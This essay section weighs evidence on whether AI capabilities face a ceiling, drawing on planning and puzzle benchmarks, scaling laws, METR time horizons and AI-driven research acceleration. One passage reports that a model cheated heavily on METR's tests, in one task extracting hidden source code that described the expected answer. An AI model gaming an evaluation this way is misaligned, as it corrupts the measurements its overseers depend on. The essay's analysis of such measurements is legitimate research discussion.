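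Two other studies help explain the difficulty. A digit in the middle of a product depends on many pairs of digits and on the carries from the right, so a model has to combine information from distant places in the text. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a model with standard training never learned to do this, while one trained to absorb its written working into its internal calculations did. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) arranged the digits in a grid in which each step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 adjustable parameters then multiplied perfectly, even when the numbers were 683 times as long as those in its training. The network can only multiply, so it isn't evidence about general AI, but its success shows that the difficulty came from how researchers presented the task and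 trained the models, not from neural networks as such.

### Planning

*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of tests in which a model must find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In its best-known part, Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests. *PlanBench* claimed only that models were poor at this kind of reasoning "as of right now".

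*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), by the benchmark's creators, went further, arguing that ordinary language models work by approximate retrieval (roughly recalling things like what they have seen) and that no amount of this would solve planning in general. Its best evidence was Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzles with the words swapped for unrelated ones. The best ordinary model solved 62.6 per cent of 600 small Blocksworld problems, but none solved as many as 5 per cent of the disguised ones.

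The same paper tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues called this a huge improvement, but o1-preview's score dropped to 23.6 per cent on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When they made 100 problems impossible to solve, it recognised only 27 as impossible and produced a full, and therefore wrong, plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

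In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) then set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, so no model could have seen the answers, and used a program to check every plan. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models couldn't use tools.

| System | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random names |
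|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planners still need far less computing power. They ran on one processor core and usually finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips. The planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, which this test didn't require. In four of the eight types of task, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random names, which may have helped it. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four types it didn't recognise.

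Results on PlanBench itself are uneven. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, solves about 97 per cent of the tasks in four of the benchmark's sections without help, while GPT-5.4 does much worse unless it has extra software to support it.

Valmeekam and colleagues may have been right about ordinary language models. GPT-4.1, which lacked the new reasoning training, still failed nearly everything in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. But this ceiling didn't protect anyone for long, because o1-preview arrived about two years after PlanBench, and about a year later the best models had caught up with specialised planners.

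### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the most widely discussed claim of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

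The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is a hedged claim of a limit in principle, and only for current approaches.

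*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely with Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that the models had to print every move, and long answers might exceed the output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, so Lawsen suggested that they were cutting their answers short before they reached the limit. When he asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, models nearly always wrote a correct one. He didn't run enough trials for a firm result, and the models may have memorized the program, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

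His other objection was decisive. The Apple team had tested River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure.

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they stood by their conclusion. The models made their first mistakes too early for length to be the cause, typically within about the first 100 moves of a ten-disk puzzle that takes 1,023. The models also often failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

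In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their results partly supported each side. When they used only solvable puzzles, the model easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. In the Tower of Hanoi, they limited the length of each answer by asking for a few moves at a time, but the model still failed with about eight disks or more.

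A small, constant error rate explains much of this. If a model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its moves, its chance of finishing without one is 0.99 to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model is equally accurate on every move, yet its score collapses as a few disks are added. It makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is, which is close to what Shojaee and colleagues saw with ten disks. A constant error rate also explains why knowing the method didn't help, since the model's trouble was in carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly numbered disks. Accuracy collapsed again, and the curve fitted a statistical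 model in which small random errors add up.

Some results don't fit these explanations. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, and an error rate of 1 per cent per move can't account for failing an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again attributed the collapse to a limit on how much a model can keep track of.

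If errors add up, a system can get further by correcting them along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate copy of a small language model. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each copy is right with probability p and the wrong answers all agree, the chance that the vote picks the right move is

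1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate per step from one in 100 to about one in 100 million. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues report that their system completed the puzzle without a mistake. But people had divided the task into steps in advance, and few real tasks divide so neatly.

### Marcus and the wall

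The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a more general claim in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that scaling laws are only observations, which may stop holding as Moore's law arguably has, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He thought bigger models were already making less progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had added a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Marcus thought AI would need hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software.

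The essay has turned out to be a poor forecast of what neural networks could do at reasoning. Its claim about scale alone is harder to judge, because the best systems now also learn by trial and error, and write and run ordinary programs. Marcus can reasonably call that a step towards the hybrid systems he advocates. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as being about why scaling "wouldn't get us to AGI", a narrower claim than its title suggests.

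Marcus called the Apple paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, though he saw a weakness in its argument. After the rebuttals, he wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that it still looked basically correct because models do well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones. He and Davis had earlier discussed a test in which AI performance dropped sharply on contest problems only hours old, which developers had had no time to train on. This is a good objection to many impressive scores, but the planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues were also new, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved two-thirds of them.

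In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He may well be right, but a system can be dangerous without being AGI, so this offers little reassurance to someone hoping for a ceiling. He also thinks hybrid systems could get past the wall, which implies that the limit depends on the method used.

### Benchmarks built to resist AI

Some researchers design tests to be hard for AI, and scores on them have risen very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-3, it must discover the rules and goal of a small game by playing it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems.

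| Benchmark | First score | Latest comparable score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory. The lower score is the right one to compare with earlier models.

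The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50. The errors may have lowered the first score, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the full set would equal only about 9 per cent on the rest.

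### Flawed questions and false ceilings

Errors in a test can create a ceiling unrelated to AI's abilities, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A model has to repair a fault in an existing program, and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

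That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the set. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might therefore score no more than about 84 per cent. If scores had levelled off there, people could easily have concluded that AI had reached its limit at programming. The unsolvable River Crossing puzzles had the same effect on a smaller scale, because no improvement in the models could have raised their scores on those puzzles above zero.

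The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so part of their success may have come from memory. The same benchmark can therefore understate progress because of flawed tests and overstate it because of leaked answers.

### Why fallen benchmarks are a biased sample

The benchmarks in the table are not a random sample of abilities, so they don't show that any limit will give way within a year or two. Companies advertise their scores on well-known tests and have good reason to train towards them. Shojaee and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests it was easier, but the models did worse. The 2024 exam had been public for longer, so its questions may have been in the training data.

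The choice of tasks adds another bias. Designers prefer questions that a computer can mark, so tests rarely cover long-term strategy, political judgement or laboratory skill. Questions that a computer can mark also suit training by trial and error. Rapid progress on coloured-grid puzzles and mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be good at running a long campaign against human opponents.

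Deliberate training is a source of error, but it also tests whether a ceiling would offer protection, because the ceiling would have to hold while companies and governments spent large sums trying to pass it. The limits reported on the three benchmarks in the table did not hold under that kind of effort. The bias from this training therefore matters least for abilities that developers want and can check automatically, such as finding flaws in software, and most for abilities that are hard to practise.

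### Weaknesses that remain

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an AI can operate a computer through long office tasks that involve several programs. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), it has 108 tasks, each of which typically takes a person about 1.6 hours. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that the largest Qwen-CUA model completed 21.2 per cent of the tasks in full and averaged 53.3 per cent with credit for partly finished work. These scores come from the model's developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, and stronger models may do better.

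The gap between the two scores suggests that the model often gets a good part of the way and then makes a mistake. It took 207 steps per task on average. If every step had the same chance of ruining the task, an error rate of about 0.75 per cent would give a completion rate of 21 per cent, and a fifth of that error rate would give about 73 per cent. This is a rough calculation, because agents can notice and repair some mistakes and the tasks vary in length. But it shows that a slight gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate on long tasks, so a low rate is poor evidence of a ceiling.

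Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in AI agents' research ability that greater reliability might not remove. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both sets of results.

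Two papers are a small sample, and a researcher who has spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it. Still, the result is useful because the agents couldn't have trained on the answers and the questions had no automatic marking scheme. It fits the idea that AI is weakest where feedback is slow and success is hard to define. Kirgis and colleagues presented it as early evidence about today's agents, not as evidence of a limit in principle. If the weakness lasted, it would slow the automation of AI research.

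Like factual errors, unreliability on long tasks is weak protection when attackers can try again. An agent that finishes a task 21 per cent of the time has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, unless an early failure alerts the defenders.

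## What growth curves can and cannot show

A test records what AI can do on one date. A trend over several years might give earlier warning of a ceiling, because growth towards a limit should slow down before it stops. The usefulness of that warning depends on the shape of the curve and how precisely researchers can measure it.

### Scaling laws and their floor

A scaling law that includes a limit has the form

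L = L₀ + k × C^(−α)

where L is a model's error in predicting the next token of a text and C is training compute. Researchers estimate the constants k, α and L₀ by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The second term shrinks as compute grows. The first, L₀, is a floor that no amount of compute removes.

The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "she asked for a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee", and no reader can know which. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 estimated the floor at 1.69. At that level, the probability a model gives the actual next token has a geometric mean of about 18 per cent. The estimate comes from one kind of model, so a better method might get below it, but some unpredictability would remain for any method and for people. The floor limits how well a model can predict text, but it is little evidence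 of a limit on ability. A model at the true floor would have learned everything that helps to predict the text, including how to find the prime factors of the large number in the earlier example.

Suppose the error is 3, the floor is 2, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the part above the floor. The error falls to 2.5, then 2.25, then 2.125. These are drops of 17 per cent, then 10, then 6, which follow the law exactly but could look like a failing method. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on the term, therefore reserves "diminishing returns" for results that are worse than the known law predicts.

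### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns are poor even when the law holds. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he takes the exponents from scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which have no floor. For compute, α is about 0.05, so halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. It also takes about 2,000 times as much data and 8,000 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, but Ord argues that they leave the exponent unchanged, so each further halving of the error still multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes research on AI, he said that after one more halving it was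 "probably" game over.

The arithmetic is right, and the physical limits discussed earlier give it some support. The cautious estimate of the room left, 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, would allow two more halvings of the error in predicting text, and Forethought's estimate of 23 would allow fewer than four. But that error is a poor measure of ability. By Ord's exponent, the almost millionfold growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 amounts to only about one halving, yet it made the models far more capable, and nobody knows what the next halving would do.

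Ord doesn't predict a ceiling either. Progress per unit of compute has been poor, but progress over time has been fast because companies had so much room to spend more. The income from better models may also grow faster than their technical scores. He thinks the inefficiency of current methods suggests that better ones exist, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet. Finding one could cause the sudden jump from unused compute described earlier.

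### The slowdown of 2024

Late in 2024, news reports described disappointing gains from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an 80,000 Hours article updated in October 2026, recounts that companies had already found another source of gains when many people concluded that progress was stalling.

The new method was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model writes out its reasoning, and if the answer is right, training adjusts the model to reason more like that. Before 2023 this didn't seem to work, because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a correct answer to learn from. Pre-training had to make them good enough first. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did little better than guessing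 in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI's o1, made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, scored 70 per cent, about as well as the experts.

Companies also let models reason for longer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising when it thought for up to 100 times as long. Ord points out that OpenAI's charts for o1 put compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

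People who inferred a ceiling from the reports of 2024 were proved wrong within months. However, reinforcement learning could grow so quickly partly because it started from a tiny share of training compute. It now uses more than half of that compute, according to 80,000 Hours, and can grow only as fast as the total. Pre-training had not reached a ceiling either. Claude Mythos scored well above the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is that Anthropic gave it a much larger pre-training run.

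### Why an S-curve looks exponential early on

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which follows the equation

dY/dt = r × Y × (1 − Y/K)

where Y is the measured ability, K is its ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. The bracket reduces the growth rate by exactly the share of the ceiling already reached. If ability doubles every 4 months at first, the doubling time is still only 4.2 months at 5 per cent of the ceiling and 5 months at 20 per cent.

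On this curve, growth from 20 to 80 per cent of the ceiling takes only 16 months, because the ratio of the distance covered to the distance remaining, Y/(K − Y), doubles every 4 months throughout. The ratio is one to four at 20 per cent and four to one at 80 per cent, so it doubles four times in between.

METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If that was 20 per cent of a ceiling, the ceiling would be at least 80 hours, or two working weeks.

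| Months from now | Share of the ceiling | Horizon with the ceiling | Horizon without a ceiling | Doubling time at that moment, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 5 months |
| 4 | 33% | 27 hours | 32 hours | 6 months |
| 8 | 50% | 40 hours | 64 hours | 8 months |
| 12 | 67% | 53 hours | 128 hours | 12 months |
| 16 | 80% | 64 hours | 256 hours | 20 months |

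Exponential growth and logistic growth towards a ceiling are hard to tell apart for the first few months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, which is 47 per cent longer. On a logistic curve, reaching 20 per cent of the ceiling lengthens the doubling time by only 25 per cent. Ability would have to reach about a third of the ceiling before the slowdown matched the gap between METR's two estimates (1 − 89/131 = 0.32). Part of that gap probably reflects a real acceleration, but the estimated doubling time also depends heavily on the starting date.

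Individual measurements are even less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, while the entire increase in the table is fourfold.

Growth curves can still rule out ceilings that are very close. Suppose analysts would notice growth slowing by a third, but not by less. If they see no slowdown at 16 hours, a logistic ceiling must be above about 50 hours. With a 4-month doubling time, growth without a ceiling would go from 16 to 50 hours in less than seven months, so a detectable slowdown would give very short notice of the ceiling. A limit that arrives abruptly, as the limit on chip clock rates did, might give no notice.

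### A fitted S-curve that failed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025. They put its inflection point, where the curve is steepest, at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at this point. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table, so the fitted curve's ceiling could hardly have been much above 7 hours. Within months, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

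Ge and colleagues' fitting method may have contributed to the error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10 per cent miss on a 160-minute horizon counted 1,600 times as much as one on a 4-minute horizon. A handful of models from 2025 therefore largely determined the result. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight.

Their second model treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves that start one after another can grow roughly exponentially for a long time and then level off after the last one. On this view, the long exponential trend comes from a series of breakthroughs, and anyone who extends it assumes that another will arrive in time. Their fit put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and began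 to diverge from METR's exponential in early July. They offered it as a plausible alternative and warned that it was not a rigorous forecast.

METR's series ended before that forecast could fail or succeed. The last point is Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

### When the test runs out

Each of METR's 228 software tasks has an estimate of how long it would take a professional. For each AI, METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles, and reads the time horizon off that curve.

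In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian test the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This uneven rise in difficulty could also hide a ceiling or create the appearance of one. If difficulty rose unusually fast beyond 16 hours, the horizon would grow more slowly even if the underlying ability improved at its usual pace. The human times are also uncertain, because METR lacked valid measurements for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

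By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and the tests could no longer measure their time horizons precisely. In January Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too low. METR now regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to its evaluation summary (2026). METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress in these capabilities is also becoming harder to track.

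Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, even if AI keeps improving. *Humanity in the Age of AI* nevertheless presents their fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose almost fivefold, as evidence of diminishing returns. The paper's line of "observed" progress is calculated from compute growth and a scaling law, so it could not have shown AI speeding up its own development.

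### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on any single one. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the recent trend at 14 to 15 points a year. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The best score has shown no sign of levelling off since then.

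The index rises steadily only if inputs keep multiplying. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that works out at about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Ord gives the growth in effective compute as about 12-fold a year, fourfold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms. Together, these figures predict about 16 points a year, close to the actual increase. Both figures rely on Epoch AI's data, so the match isn't fully independent, but it suggests that companies are getting roughly the returns expected from their inputs.

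A shortage of chips or money would also slow the index's growth. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the index would rise by about 9 points a year. If algorithms slowed in proportion to compute, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, it would rise by about 4 points a year, and a horizon that now doubles every 4 months would take about 16 months to double. Either slowdown would be drastic, and a reader might not be able to tell it from the approach to a ceiling by looking at a graph alone.

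### Signs of slower progress

The best evidence of slower progress comes from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published by the writer Ramez Naam in November 2026, compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam argues that the length of task OpenAI's AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. He had already interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in September.

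This seriously challenges the use of METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office or laboratory. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling, partly because it covers only a few months and partly because people tend to give better tools harder jobs, which can keep the success rate flat while ability rises. If the gap persists, it would support the idea that AI is levelling off on messy work but still improving at software, where attackers already find it useful.

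Anthropic's estimates of its own pace of progress have risen, though they had looked like another sign of restraint. In September 2026 the company still found no sustained doubling of that pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists the successive figures: at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, and the 1.9 mentioned earlier, from METR's report of 5 November.

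METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI.

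The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check much of the argument.

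Even an acceleration of 1.4 is the opposite of what a single S-curve predicts. It is compatible with the relay that Ge and colleagues describe, in which a new method speeds up growth before it levels off too.

### Whether AI research could pass a method-bound ceiling

If AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, they might find a way round a ceiling that stops human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question: when would AI's contribution to research make progress accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute? They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

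(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year, which suggests that efficiency rises about in proportion to research input. The capability index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. For progress to sustain itself, each extra index point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that the increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

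At 9 per cent, the product is 0.59. Feedback eventually multiplies the direct effect of an improvement by about 2.4, since 1/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4. The process still runs out unless people add more inputs. At 12 per cent the multiplier would be about 4.5, so near the threshold, a modest increase in AI's usefulness makes a large difference. The figures in this calculation are rough, and engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence.

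The model also shows how an acceleration could end early:

- AI may improve only part of the process, and the rest then becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes.
- Some parts have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double it.
- AI may become much better at well-defined research tasks without improving as much at the broader work that matters to the economy.

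In a 2026 research note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

A method-bound ceiling would break the loop at the third quantity. If more effective compute no longer improved the abilities in question, making training cheaper would not improve them either, however good AI became at it. To improve them further, the AI would have to find a different method.

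There is less evidence that it can do this. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current agents to robots that pick the fruit within easy reach. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of the conclusions in METR's report matched his own, and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This finding is consistent with AI agents' failure to answer the questions from the two unpublished papers. But METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

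A growth curve can't settle whether AI will hit a ceiling, because an ability that AI lacks has no curve to extend. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which mentioned none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil suggests estimating how much computation it would take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. His upper limit is 10⁴⁵ operations, based on how much useful computation evolution could have done. His lower limit is what people have already used, perhaps 10³⁰. If every order of magnitude in between is equally likely and the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20 per cent. He halves this to 10 per cent to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher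 because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

Like the earlier even spread over orders of magnitude, this mostly reflects ignorance. But it shows how AIs doing research could matter even without brilliant ideas. If they searched ten times as efficiently as people do, the same spending would cover one more order of magnitude, and Erdil's 20 per cent would rise to about 27 per cent.

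## How to test a claimed ceiling before relying on it

If AI made no progress at some ability for a year, many people would suspect a ceiling. How much their confidence should rise depends on how often such a year would happen without one. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the stall with a ceiling ÷ probability of the stall without one)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone is 10 per cent confident that an ability has a ceiling at its present level, which is odds of 1 to 9. A ceiling would make a year without gains very likely, say 90 per cent. If such a year has a 30 per cent chance of happening without a ceiling, the ratio is 3. After seeing one, the person's odds become 3 to 9, so they should be 25 per cent confident. If the chance without a ceiling is only 5 per cent, the ratio is 18 and the person should be 67 per cent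 confident.

Reaching 90 per cent, roughly what the cultural plateau fan needed earlier, takes odds of 9 to 1 and therefore, starting from 10 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 81. Waiting is a slow way to get there. Four stalled years with a ratio of 3 each would be enough (3⁴ = 81) if each year were separate evidence, but a shortage of chips or money can last for several years. If a stall without a ceiling continues into the next year 80 per cent of the time, each year after the first has a ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and reaching 81 would take 28 more years.

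A good test works faster. Suppose outside teams try hard to break the claim, and would fail 90 per cent of the time if the ceiling were real but only 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. Their failure is then 4.5 times as likely with a ceiling as without one, and combining this with the ratio of 18 for the rarer kind of stall gives 18 × 4.5 = 81. These numbers are invented, and multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two results don't share a cause, such as a general shortage of ideas. The aim is to find evidence that would rarely appear without a ceiling, and most of the seven steps below serve that aim.

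### Step 1: State the claim so that it can fail

A testable claim specifies the capability, the level, the methods it covers, the budget and an end date. Nobody can test the claim that AI will never have good judgement, because people can always disagree about what counts as good judgement.

In November 2026 METR published tests in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who suspects a ceiling here could make a claim that a single system could disprove: before the end of 2030, no AI system of any design, given up to $100,000 of computing per attempt, will produce an evaluation that METR's staff find useful in more than one attempt in 20.

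A claimed ceiling should state the budget and tools used in the test, because a score reflects both the model and the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits those conditions describes a testing configuration rather than the model alone.

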